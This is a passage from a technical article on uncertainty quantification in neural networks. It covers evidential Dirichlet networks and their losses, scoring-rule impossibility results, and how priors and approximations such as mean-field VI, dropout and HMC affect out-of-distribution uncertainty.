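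### From evidence to probabilities

To produce evidence, Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax layer of an ordinary classifier with one that can't go below zero, such as a layer of ReLU units. If its outputs are e₁, …, e_K, the steps described earlier are, in symbols,

α_k = e_k + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S.

where the α_k are the Dirichlet parameters, S is the total evidence plus K, the p_k are the expected class probabilities and u is the uncertainty.

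Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and returns evidence of 7, 2 and 0 for one photograph. The parameters are 8, 3 and 1, so S is 12, the expected probabilities are 67%, 25% and 8%, and u is 0.25. Evidence of 79, 29 and 9 would give parameters of 80, 30 and 10 and the same expected probabilities, but u would fall to 0.025 and the standard deviation of the cat probability from 0.13 to 0.04. An ordinary classifier would return the same three percentages in both cases.

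The "evidence" in a Dirichlet network is whatever number the network has learned to output. The term can mislead because the network doesn't count anything, whereas in the Beta-prior calculation each unit added to a parameter was an actual observation.

### The three terms of the loss

For one training image, let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss of Sensoy and colleagues is

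Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

The first term is the squared error of the expected probabilities. If the photograph shows a cat, this term is 0.181 for both outputs above.

The second term is the variance of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. It falls from 0.037 when S is 12 to 0.004 when S is 120, so minimizing it favors more total evidence even when the expected probabilities stay the same.

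Only the third term pulls the output towards the flat distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and α̃ is a copy of the parameters with the true class reset to 1. The term therefore penalizes only evidence for wrong classes. The penalty is 0.63 for the first output, which has 2 units of evidence for "dog", and 3.33 for the second. At full weight (λ = 1), the total loss is 0.84 for the first output and 3.52 for the second.

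This loss does not penalize evidence for the right class. An output of 79, 0 and 0 has a loss of about 0.0015, and more evidence for "cat" would lower it further. The loss therefore sets no upper limit on certainty when the labels are unambiguous.

None of the three terms involves an unfamiliar input. The flat pull operates on digits, where it trains the network to give no evidence to the nine wrong classes. A letter may then get little evidence because it lacks the patterns the network associates with any digit, but the loss does not guarantee this, and it can easily fail far from the data. In a ReLU network with ReLU outputs, as the input moves outward along a ray, each evidence value eventually becomes linear in distance or stays at zero. If even one keeps growing, u tends to zero. This fits the experiment of Grefsrud and colleagues, whose evidential network was nearly certain far from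 its training data.

### Supplying the unfamiliar inputs

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, supply the missing assumption about OOD inputs by including a sample of them in the training set. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) write the networks' training objective as two divergences, each between the network's output distribution and a target. For a familiar image, the target is a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 + ν for the true class and 1 for each other class, where ν is a large number that the developer picks. For an OOD image, the target is the flat Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are all 1. With three classes and ν = 100, a cat photograph should get parameters of 101, 1 and 1, and an OOD photograph should get 1, 1 and 1. Dividing the number of classes by the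 sum of the parameters gives uncertainties of 0.03 for the cat and 1 for the OOD photograph.

The developer thus specifies what the network should output on the unfamiliar inputs in the sample. Its output on other OOD inputs depends on how it generalizes from that sample.

Posterior networks, a later design, need no OOD sample. For each class, they multiply the number of training images by the estimated density of the new image's features within that class, and use the result as evidence for the class. As the density approaches zero, so does the evidence, and the output returns to the prior.

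Shen and colleagues proved that several of these losses are equivalent, although their inventors justified some by variational inference and others by a general theory of updating beliefs. If a prior network measures divergence in the direction that later versions use and has no OOD sample, its objective is equivalent to those of posterior networks and a variational method called belief matching, with ν equal to 1/λ. If two of these methods disagree about a letter, the reason could therefore be the prior, the form of the output or the OOD sample, but not the theory used to justify the loss.

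### Digits and letters

Sensoy and colleagues trained a small evidential convolutional network on MNIST digits and tested it on notMNIST, a dataset of letters. For comparison, they used the same architecture to train an ordinary softmax network, a network with Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks with variational approximations. Every method's accuracy on digits was between 99.1% and 99.5%, and the evidential network's was 99.3%.

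They computed the entropy of each method's expected class probabilities on the letters. The evidential network's values were much closer to the maximum, log 10, than those of any other method. The results are plotted as curves, without a summary number. The methods ranked in the same order in a second test, where the networks learned five classes of CIFAR-10 (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and then received images from the other five. Steiner's question about whether so much uncertainty is correct concerns this second experiment.

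The experiment can't settle that question, because Sensoy and colleagues treated maximum entropy on letters as the ideal. Maximum entropy means equal probability for all ten digits, which is also the mean of the flat distribution in their loss, so the method came closest to an ideal built into its own training objective. The curves also cover only letters, so a method that gave maximum entropy to every image, including digits, would have looked perfect. The evidential network did better than that on digits. When Sensoy and colleagues discarded its more uncertain predictions, accuracy on the rest rose, reaching 100% at strict thresholds.

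High uncertainty is easier to justify for a rotated digit, because the digit has a right answer. As an image of a 1 was gradually rotated, the ordinary network classified it as a 2 with high probability between about 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

The experiment doesn't isolate a cause either, because the evidential network differed from its competitors in loss, output layer and way of representing uncertainty all at once.

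### Why more data leaves the uncertainty unchanged

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* whether minimising this kind of loss makes epistemic uncertainty shrink as observations accumulate. Their simplest case was coin tosses, where the method must return a distribution over the coin's unknown probability of heads.

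Without the pull toward a flat distribution, the loss scores probabilities drawn from the reported distribution against the observed toss and averages the scores. With the usual scores, such as squared error, reporting the mean with certainty always does at least as well as spreading the distribution around it, because spread only adds variance (the second term in the loss above). The best report is therefore complete certainty that the probability is 0.7, whether the data are 7 heads in 10 tosses or 700 in 1,000.

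Adding the penalty that pulls the report toward a flat distribution prevents this collapse but doesn't make the uncertainty respond to the amount of data. The loss is a sum over training examples, and the penalty is added once for each example. With ten times as many tosses and the same share of heads, the sum is ten times larger for every possible report, so the same report still minimises it. By contrast, the prior enters Bayes's rule only once, however many observations there are, which is why a posterior narrows as data accumulate.

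For the losses based on cross-entropy, Shen and colleagues derived the exact optimum. If the true class probabilities at an input are η_k, the best parameters are

α_k = 1 + η_k / λ.

With true probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a λ of 0.1 gives parameters of 8, 3 and 2 and an uncertainty of 0.23. A λ of 0.01 gives 71, 21 and 11 and an uncertainty of 0.03. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula. The sum S is K + 1/λ for every familiar input, so one setting determines the uncertainty of all of them. When the researchers trained networks on samples of increasing size, test accuracy rose while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. (The formula doesn't cover the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues, which uses squared error and exempts the true class from the penalty. The argument about ten times as many tosses does cover it.)

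For a coin, the correct λ after N tosses is 1/N, which makes the parameters equal to 1 plus the observed counts, the exact posterior under a flat prior. So 1/λ acts as the number of observations behind each prediction. In an image classifier that number ought to vary, since thousands of training images resemble an ordinary 8 and perhaps none resemble a B, yet λ is the same for all inputs. Bengs and colleagues considered making λ fall as the dataset grows, but objected that the uncertainty would still be controlled externally.

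Shen and colleagues found an error in two of the paper's proofs, which set the entropy of a single point to zero when it is minus infinity. The penalty on complete certainty is therefore infinite, so any positive λ prevents the distribution from collapsing to a point, contrary to the paper's claim that too small a λ allows this. The paper also claimed that too large a λ keeps the distribution from ever narrowing to a point. This is true of every positive λ, so some uncertainty remains even with infinite data.

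The other problem is that the simulations seem to contradict the theory. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, compared with 9.97 bits for a flat distribution. The simulation probably counted the penalty once for the whole dataset. The best distribution would then be roughly a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), where N is the number of tosses. Its entropy after 1,000 tosses would be 4.87 bits, which matches the 4.869 that Bengs and colleagues report. This is a form of Bayesian updating, and its uncertainty shrinks with more data, as it should. The simulations therefore don't test the loss that the paper criticises.

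### Could a better loss exist?

A loss is strictly proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss only by stating what they believe. Squared error and log loss have this property for ordinary probabilities, which is why a classifier can learn class probabilities from labels alone. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for an equivalent loss for second-order distributions and concluded that there seems to be none.

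A short calculation shows why a strictly proper one can't exist. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the second-order distribution R when the outcome is y. Someone whose real belief is Q expects a loss of

Σ m_y L(R, y),

where m_y is the average probability that Q gives to outcome y. Nothing about Q except its average enters the sum. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails but has no idea which. Both expect heads with probability 50%, so every report has the same expected loss for both of them. No loss can make honesty the only best policy for each.

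Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish these beliefs, since under the second belief the results always match. But a training set seldom has several independent labels for the same image. Bengs and colleagues note that methods get around this by assuming that outcomes at nearby inputs are representative of each other. In a Gaussian process, the kernel encodes this kind of assumption, which the data alone can't supply.

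The 2023 preprint claims slightly more than this calculation proves. It states that no loss in two broad classes is always minimised by an honest report, even if ties are allowed. With two outcomes, the squared error of the average prediction appears to be a counterexample, because an honest report minimises it. Any other report with the same average also minimises it, so this loss gives no reason to be honest about the spread. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning at this level is necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior, which influences how much uncertainty is reported.

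The result applies to losses that compare a second-order distribution with single labels. Shen and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply if a developer first constructs a reasonable second-order distribution by other means and then trains the network to match it.

### A test against retrained networks

Measuring how far a network's reported uncertainty is from a sensible value requires a reference to compare it with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a reference distribution. It consists of the predictions that many ordinary networks make at a given input when each is trained on a separate training set of the same size, drawn from the true process. The spread of those predictions shows how much the answer depends on which training set was drawn.

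Resampling requires access to the true process, which is available only in an artificial problem. The experiment used one input x between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 points, and each size was resampled 100 times. The second-order networks had the same two hidden layers as the ordinary ones but returned the two parameters of a Beta distribution. The test inputs ran from 0 to 1, so half of that range had no training data.

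Without a penalty, the network that averaged the loss over its distribution gave extremely narrow intervals, as the theory predicts. In a longer run of 15,000 passes through the data, its two parameters were still growing at the end. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no data. None of the six values of λ tested, between 0 and 0.5, brought the distributions much closer to the reference.

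They also tested a loss that scores only the average prediction. Under that loss, the two possible outputs for the cat photograph (8, 3 and 1, or 80, 30 and 10) get the same score, so the loss does not constrain the uncertainty. Repeated runs on the same training data did give very different uncertainties.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget. Minimising the data loss plus λ times a penalty is equivalent to minimising the data loss under a fixed limit on the total penalty. The choice of λ therefore sets the total uncertainty the network reports across the training points, and the data affect only how the network divides that total among them. They prove only that the output differs from the reference for some λ and some input. Most of the evidence comes from their experiment, which covers small networks and one-dimensional inputs.

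The reference isn't the true epistemic uncertainty either, as they acknowledge, because it depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser of the retrained networks. Between 0.5 and 1, it reflects how those networks happen to extrapolate, much as a deep ensemble would. A mismatch there shows that two methods disagree on OOD inputs, but not which is right. The comparison is more damaging between 0 and 0.5, because the reference there measures real sensitivity to the sample.

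### Why the rankings can still be good

Jürgens and colleagues concede that OOD detection, one of the tasks for which researchers recommend evidential networks, needs only relative values. Shen and colleagues' formula shows how an arbitrary value can rank inputs well. Training drives S towards K + 1/λ on familiar inputs. If S is lower on most unfamiliar inputs, the ranking is good, whatever λ is and whether or not the values mean anything.

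Shen and colleagues compare this to an established kind of OOD detector that uses an energy score. The detector sums the exponentials of a classifier's logits and flags inputs for which the sum is small. One version trains the classifier to make the sum large on familiar inputs and small on sample OOD inputs, which is almost what a prior network does with S.

On CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ, tested from 0.0001 to 0.1, generally gave a higher average AUROC across four OOD datasets. With ten classes, the formula gives familiar inputs an S of 20 and an uncertainty of 0.5 when λ is 0.1, and an S of 10,010 and an uncertainty of 0.001 when λ is 0.0001. The smaller λ leaves far more room for unfamiliar inputs to receive a noticeably higher uncertainty. It also weakens the only term that pushes the network towards "I do not know", and the network then reports near-certainty on every familiar input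 regardless of how much data there was. A developer who tunes λ for detection therefore gets uncertainty values that are useless as measures of knowledge.

In a wider comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the older Dirichlet methods detected OOD inputs about equally well. Neither OOD training data nor density estimates gave a clear advantage, even though both try to build in an assumption about unfamiliar inputs directly. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of methods trained on OOD data to the architecture, and to the difficulty of estimating densities in more than a few dimensions.

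### Repairs

The best results in that comparison came from distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the spread of predictions from many networks. Shen and colleagues trained several classifiers on random subsets of the data and then fitted a Dirichlet network to their predictions. This network was nearly the best at both detecting OOD inputs and flagging its own mistakes, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew. Training takes a lot of compute, but each prediction still takes a single pass.

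The method works by shifting the assumption to the original classifiers. Its uncertainty now comes from their disagreement, and Shen and colleagues state that these classifiers must agree on familiar inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Ensembles aren't guaranteed to do that. The Dirichlet network also imitates the classifiers only on the training inputs, so its output for a letter still depends on how it generalizes.

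Another response is to accept the criticism and treat the evidential network as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) does this when estimating the relevance of search results from users' clicks. It argues that an entropy penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing in practice. That is consistent with the parameters that were still growing after 15,000 passes, but it means the reported uncertainty also depends on when training stops.

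*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead uses possibility theory, which rates each hypothesis by its plausibility relative to the best one, so the ratings needn't add up to one. The resulting loss takes about ten lines of code, and the paper claims competitive performance on a range of benchmarks. But the loss is still an average over training examples plus λ times a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Copying every example ten times would not move its minimum, so the change of theory doesn't by itself make the uncertainty depend on the amount of data.

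### The letter B again

Dirichlet networks support the first half of Steiner's conjecture unusually well. The impossibility results imply that something other than the labels must determine the reported uncertainty. In the formula for familiar inputs, that something is the prior and λ, which anyone can change with predictable results. Control is much weaker for unfamiliar inputs because the loss applies only to training examples.

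The form of the output also contains an assumption that affects Steiner's example. Evidence can't be negative, so every parameter is at least 1 and no class can have an expected probability below 1/S, which equals u/K. For a network to give the digit 2 a probability of 1%, S must be at least 100, so u can be at most 0.1. The network can therefore give his preferred answer for a B, which favours 8 and 3 and rules out 2, only if it also reports low uncertainty.

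Belief matching allows other priors. With a prior of 0.1 per class instead of 1, the network could bring the probability of a 2 down to 1% with 9 units of evidence instead of 90. It would also become confident with less evidence on every other input, as happened with the Beta prior when its parameter was small.

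## Small experiments that separate the prior from the approximation

In a Bayesian neural network (BNN), unlike a Dirichlet network, the prior and the training data determine a posterior at every input, however far the input is from the data. But practitioners usually have to approximate that posterior. If a BNN is confident that a letter B is an 8, the prior may imply that confidence, or the approximation may have lost uncertainty that the exact posterior contained.

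Researchers can separate the effect of the prior from that of the approximation on a small enough problem. With a few dozen data points and hidden units, HMC can come close to the exact posterior. The GP that corresponds to an infinitely wide network provides a second reference, and for regression it can be computed from a formula. The two computations have little in common, so if they agree, neither is likely to be far wrong. Researchers can then vary either the prior or the inference method while keeping the other fixed.

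### Changing the architecture

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two round clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the problem as regression so that the GP posteriors would be exact. They compared infinitely wide networks of ReLU, cosine and radial units, then sampled finite versions of the same networks with HMC.

The infinitely wide networks in the experiment all fitted the training targets well, but their uncertainty elsewhere differed greatly. The cosine network's uncertainty was low on the two training clusters and high everywhere else, like that of a GP with an RBF kernel. The radial network's uncertainty also rose around the clusters but faded towards the edge of the plot. The ReLU network's uncertainty didn't follow the shape of the data.

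The table compares the posterior standard deviation of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer to that of a GP with an RBF kernel, on a reduced version of the problem with one observation at each cluster centre. The settings for the weights, biases, noise and length-scale are D'Angelo and Henning's.

| Input | Distance to nearest observation | ReLU network | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
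| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0, 0) | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| (4, 0) | 2.8 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

The last three inputs are equally far from the data, and the RBF kernel treats them alike. The ReLU network is more than twice as uncertain at (4, 0) as at the origin. The prior variance at (4, 4) is 9.5, but the data remove 92% of it because the observation at (2, 2) lies in the same direction from the origin.

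D'Angelo and Henning repeated the comparison with training points on two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Only the RBF kernel and the radial network gave higher uncertainty in those empty regions. In a classification version of the two-cluster problem, draws from the ReLU network's posterior agreed closely even in some regions without data. Approximation error can't easily explain these results, because the finite networks sampled with HMC behaved like their exact infinite counterparts.

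### Changing the prior on the weights

The prior over functions depends on the distribution of the weights as well as the architecture. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning used the same network and HMC throughout, but changed the variance of the Gaussian prior on each weight. One version used a fixed variance, and the other divided the variance by the layer's width. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty outside the data differed greatly.

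The output adds up the contributions of all the units in the last hidden layer. If the variance of each weight stays fixed as the layer gets wider, the variance of the sum grows with the width, and extra layers compound the effect. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four hidden layers of 50 units with a standard normal prior on every parameter. At the origin, the first layer's units receive only their biases, which have variance 1. With ReLU units, each later layer multiplies the variance by 25 and adds 1, which gives 26, then 651, then 16,276 and finally about 407,000 at the output. The output's standard deviation is therefore about 640, whereas people usually rescale the data to have a standard deviation of 1.

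Foong and colleagues describe this standard normal prior as common practice. It looks like a neutral default, so users may accept it without realizing that it is an assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

### Better predictions, worse detection

D'Angelo and Henning's periodic test used 35 noisy observations of a sine wave between 0 and 12.5, almost exactly two periods. Only the RBF kernel flagged inputs outside the training range. On withheld data, the periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, though the reported spreads (0.008 and 0.016) are large relative to the difference.

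They also measured the marginal likelihood, the probability that a prior assigns to the training data, which Bayesians often use to choose between priors. Its logarithm was −23.5 for the periodic kernel and −27.6 for the RBF kernel, so the data were roughly 58 times as probable under the periodic one. A user who chose between them this way would therefore pick the periodic prior, which can't flag unfamiliar inputs.

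Part of D'Angelo and Henning's case for a trade-off between generalizing well and detecting OOD inputs rests on PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected error on new data from the training distribution. For a given dataset, the bound gets tighter as the training error and the divergence of the posterior from the prior fall. The divergence is small if the prior already favoured functions like those that fit the data. Narrowing the prior to such functions therefore tightens the bound, but it also lowers uncertainty on OOD inputs. The bound was indeed tighter for the periodic kernel.

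They claim only that the two aims can conflict, and one can often reduce the conflict. In the earlier example of a single observation at x = 1 under a periodic kernel, the posterior variance was 0.0099 at both x = 3 and x = 31. Multiplying that kernel by an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 10 encodes the belief that the pattern drifts slowly, and raises the variance to 0.049 at x = 3 and 1.0 at x = 31. The new model can still use the repetition between nearby periods, and it flags distant inputs. However, it loses the periodic kernel's prediction at x = 31, which would be right if the process never drifted. The conflict is therefore strongest for extrapolation and much milder for accuracy within the training range.

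### Changing the approximation

Foong and colleagues kept the prior fixed and changed the inference. Their data also formed two clusters in the plane, and their network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. They compared HMC and the infinite-width GP with two methods that need less computation, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field VI. Mean-field VI is the common form of variational inference that treats all weights as independent.

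HMC and the GP gave nearly identical results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than on them. Mean-field VI and dropout gave uncertainty as low between the clusters as on them.

For dropout, a short proof explains why. Suppose that the method drops hidden units but not inputs, so that the first layer is fixed. The output is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b,

where ψ is the ReLU function, aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i, which is linear in x apart from a constant, and the output weights wᵢ are random. Dropout switches the units off independently, so their variances add:

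Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

Each ψ(aᵢ(x))² is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, and between any two points a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. So if the variance is low on both clusters, it is low everywhere on the line between them.

In mean-field VI the first layer is random too, and the bound is looser. Foong and colleagues prove that the variance at a point between p and q is at most the sum of the variances at p and q. This holds when the line from p to q passes through the origin and the point is closer to the origin than both p and q are. It also holds when the line crosses a coordinate plane at right angles and the point is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

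The bounds apply to the two-observation example above, since the line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2) passes through the origin. If a mean-field network with one hidden layer matches the exact standard deviation of 0.14 at both observations, its standard deviation at the origin is at most 0.20. For a dropout network, the limit is 0.14. The exact posterior standard deviation at the origin is 0.60 with the ReLU prior and 1.00 with the RBF prior. Replacing the RBF prior with the ReLU prior lowers the standard deviation by 0.40, and the mean-field approximation lowers it by at least another 0.40.

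The approximation loses this uncertainty because it ignores correlations between weights. Suppose two hidden units contribute to the output at an observed point. The data determine the sum of their contributions but not each unit's share. In the exact posterior, both units' weights can remain very uncertain because an error in one cancels an error in the other. At a point in the gap, the units contribute in different proportions, so the errors no longer cancel. If the weights are independent, their errors don't systematically cancel even at the observed point, so the variance there can be low only if both weights are nearly certain.

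Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, as Foong and colleagues acknowledge, so convexity isn't a fault in itself. The comparison with HMC and the GP shows that the approximation is at fault here.

The theorems cover only fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and the mean-field bound covers only some lines through input space. That bound also depends on where the origin is, so in one dimension it doesn't apply to a gap between clusters at x = 1 and x = 3. But people usually centre their data, which puts the origin in the middle, and Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour along lines between random points. The bounds also apply only to gaps in the data, and a convex variance can still grow beyond the data.

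In practice, dropout's uncertainty may not grow away from the training points. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with a GP and a BNN. The uncertainty of the GP and the BNN rose both between and beyond the training points, while dropout's stayed roughly constant, even though a well-known derivation presents it as an approximation to a deep GP.

### Whether depth helps

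In principle, the restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that such mean-field networks can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. The same holds for dropout networks if dropout is not applied to the inputs. In the mean-field construction, one unit in the second layer computes the desired mean, and another computes the square root of the desired variance h(x). The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the unit adds h(x) to the variance and nothing to the mean.

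The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that training will find it. Foong and colleagues divided the GP's standard deviation by that of each approximation at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. Both approximations were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident on the clusters, and adding layers didn't help.

In a further test, a deep network began training from weights that already gave suitable uncertainty in the gap, but training removed that uncertainty. The objective must therefore be at least partly responsible for the problem, not just the optimizer's failure to reach a good solution.

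*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic about depth. It stresses that the one-layer theorem holds only under certain conditions, and reports that a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed significant uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the prior and the dataset. Foong and colleagues note that related work in favour of deep mean-field networks scaled its priors differently and judged quality by other criteria. A user therefore can't predict from these results whether depth will fix the problem.

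### What the lost uncertainty costs

Foong and colleagues also tested whether the missing uncertainty matters for active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to label next. They used a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 input features and 11,934 cases. Each model started with five random cases, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the case where its variance was highest. The table compares the resulting root-mean-square error with the error from choosing cases at random. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of about 1.

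| Model | One hidden layer: active | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: active | Four hidden layers: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width GP | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, mean-field VI selected cases so badly that it did little better than a model that had learned nothing. It selected many cases from clusters far from the centre of the data and none from the clusters nearest to it, as expected of a method that can't be uncertain between clusters. Here the approximation changed how inputs ranked by uncertainty as well as the size of the uncertainty. With four layers, active selection no longer hurt either approximation, but it didn't clearly help.

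This comparison is less clean than the one with two clusters. HMC would have taken too long to run at every step, so the only reference is the infinitely wide network, which differs from the others in width as well as inference.

### Do Gaussian processes always give high uncertainty?

GPs did well in these comparisons, which might suggest that imitating them is the safest course. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) recommends doing so. According to its abstract, GP methods "always yield high uncertainty estimates" on OOD data, while BNNs and dropout do not.

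Their first experiment used two tight clusters with the same centres as D'Angelo and Henning's, but as a classification problem. A GP with an RBF kernel was uncertain far from both clusters. The dropout network and the BNNs trained with VI and with HMC were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

Since the HMC network behaved like the others, a crude approximation is unlikely to be the main reason for its confidence. But the GP had a different prior from the networks, so the experiment can't show that GPs as such are better. It lacked a control, a GP with a ReLU network's kernel. D'Angelo and Henning ran one on a similar regression dataset, and it didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well.

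Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem for two classes and a standard approximation to the GP posterior. If the kernel gives a new input almost no covariance with any training input, the data barely affect the prediction, so the logit keeps its prior mean of zero and the two classes get probabilities close to one half. The proof is sound, but not every kernel meets its condition. The RBF kernel meets it at any large distance. The linear kernel gives x = 31 a covariance of 31 with an observation at x = 1, and the periodic kernel gives it the largest covariance possible. Liu and colleagues concede that a GP will miss OOD inputs if its kernel overestimates their similarity to the data, so the word "always" must be dropped.

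Their result also depends on the kind of OOD input. They trained models on handwritten 0s and 1s, then tested them on blends of two training images, t times a 1 plus (1 − t) times a 0. For t below 0 or above 1, which exaggerates one digit and subtracts the other, the GP was uncertain but the BNNs and dropout were not. (The GP worked on 20 features from a trained network, not on pixels.) But it isn't obvious that subtracting a faint 0 from a 1 should cause much doubt. Dropout did well on the digits 2 to 9, where its average entropy was between 0.33 and 0.50, out of a possible maximum of 0.69, compared with 0.04 for 0s and 0.02 for 1s.

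Even an RBF kernel doesn't guarantee high uncertainty. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave their GP two statistically identical classes, it correctly predicted 0.5 everywhere. But they had let the software tune the kernel's prior variance to the data, and that variance shrank towards zero as the dataset grew. The standard deviation of the predicted probability therefore fell almost to zero at every input. The entropy of the same prediction, which Liu and colleagues used as their score, would have been at its maximum.

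### Changing everything at once

In their main experiments, Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on two artificial datasets, varying the prior, the approximation and the loss together. The results can show how the methods behave as people use them, but not which part of a method is responsible for its behavior.

All six methods were reasonably calibrated on familiar inputs, and more data improved their calibration. Growing the training set from 250 to 10,000 points lowered the average uncertainty on test data or left it unchanged for every method except the evidential network, whose uncertainty rose. The GP's uncertainty fell even far from the data because the tuned prior variance also fell.

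Grefsrud and colleagues also varied learning rates, network sizes and other settings, but found no deep-learning method that was consistently uncertain far from the data. Some settings raised the uncertainty, but mostly in networks that fitted the familiar data poorly. Bounded units lowered the networks' extreme probabilities from about 1 to about 0.8. However, the results varied widely with direction from the centre and changed between datasets.

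It is less clear that the networks were wrong. In both datasets, a point's distance r from the centre follows a gamma distribution whose parameters depend on the class. In the second dataset, the two densities are proportional to r²e^(−r/2) and r²e^(−r/4). The second divided by the first is proportional to e^(r/4), so the log-odds are exactly linear in r. Far from the data, the logits of a ReLU network are also linear along any ray, which explains why the networks extrapolated so well on that dataset. In the first dataset, the log-odds include an extra 2 log r term, and the networks' estimates in the tail were first too low and then too high.

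At r = 700 the true odds overwhelmingly favour one class in each dataset, and the networks favoured that class. The GP's probability of 0.5 was a wrong estimate of the frequency, but it reflected the absence of data. A user could not have determined from the training set which extrapolation to trust. They would have had good reason to prefer the networks if they knew that the log-odds were nearly linear, and the GP if they knew nothing about the tails.

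Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their three datasets and the methods they tried. They recommend that scientists instead build artificial data with the mathematical properties of their own problem and test the candidate methods on it.

### From the plane to images

The advantage of the RBF kernel in two dimensions didn't carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and treated each pair as a regression problem with labels −1 and 1, so that GP inference stayed exact. They trained on 1,000 images of one pair, then used the other eight digits and photographs of clothing as OOD inputs. These are averages over the five pairs:

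| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length-scale 1 | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, length-scale 5 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, length-scale 10 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The ReLU kernel had looked unsuitable on two-dimensional data, but it detected clothing slightly better than any of the RBF kernels and matched or nearly matched the best of them on digits. The length-scale mattered more than the choice between ReLU and RBF kernels.

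D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's problem with images to its pixel-by-pixel measure of distance. By that measure, some OOD images are closer to the training set than some test digits are. A length-scale short enough to make the model uncertain about those OOD images therefore also makes it uncertain about those digits. With two-dimensional data, by contrast, we can see from a plot which inputs are unfamiliar and which distances matter.

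Uncertainty between clusters may also matter less for images. Foong and colleagues point out that in high dimensions the region between data points can have very little volume, so new inputs may seldom fall there. This argument applies less to their propulsion data, because most of the variation lay along a single direction.

The exact reference is also impractical to compute for larger networks. Foong and colleagues ran HMC only on networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, because they had difficulty ensuring that it had converged on larger ones. The infinite-width GP remains available, but its kernel is fixed before training, whereas an image classifier learns features that determine which images count as similar. Henning and colleagues also said that the available computing power had limited their earlier experiments to low-dimensional problems.

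D'Angelo and Henning point out that we can't use an OOD benchmark to judge a new approximation to a BNN unless we know how well the exact posterior does on the same images. If the exact posterior is a poor detector, a high score could even mean that the approximation is bad.

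## Near-exact Bayesian inference on image classifiers

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, computed such a reference for a small but realistic image classifier. They ran HMC on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, with the CIFAR-10 photographs as training data. The computation used 512 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning) and took more than 60 million epochs, or passes through the training set. An ordinary training run on CIFAR-10 might take 300 epochs, so that many epochs could have trained about 200,000 networks.

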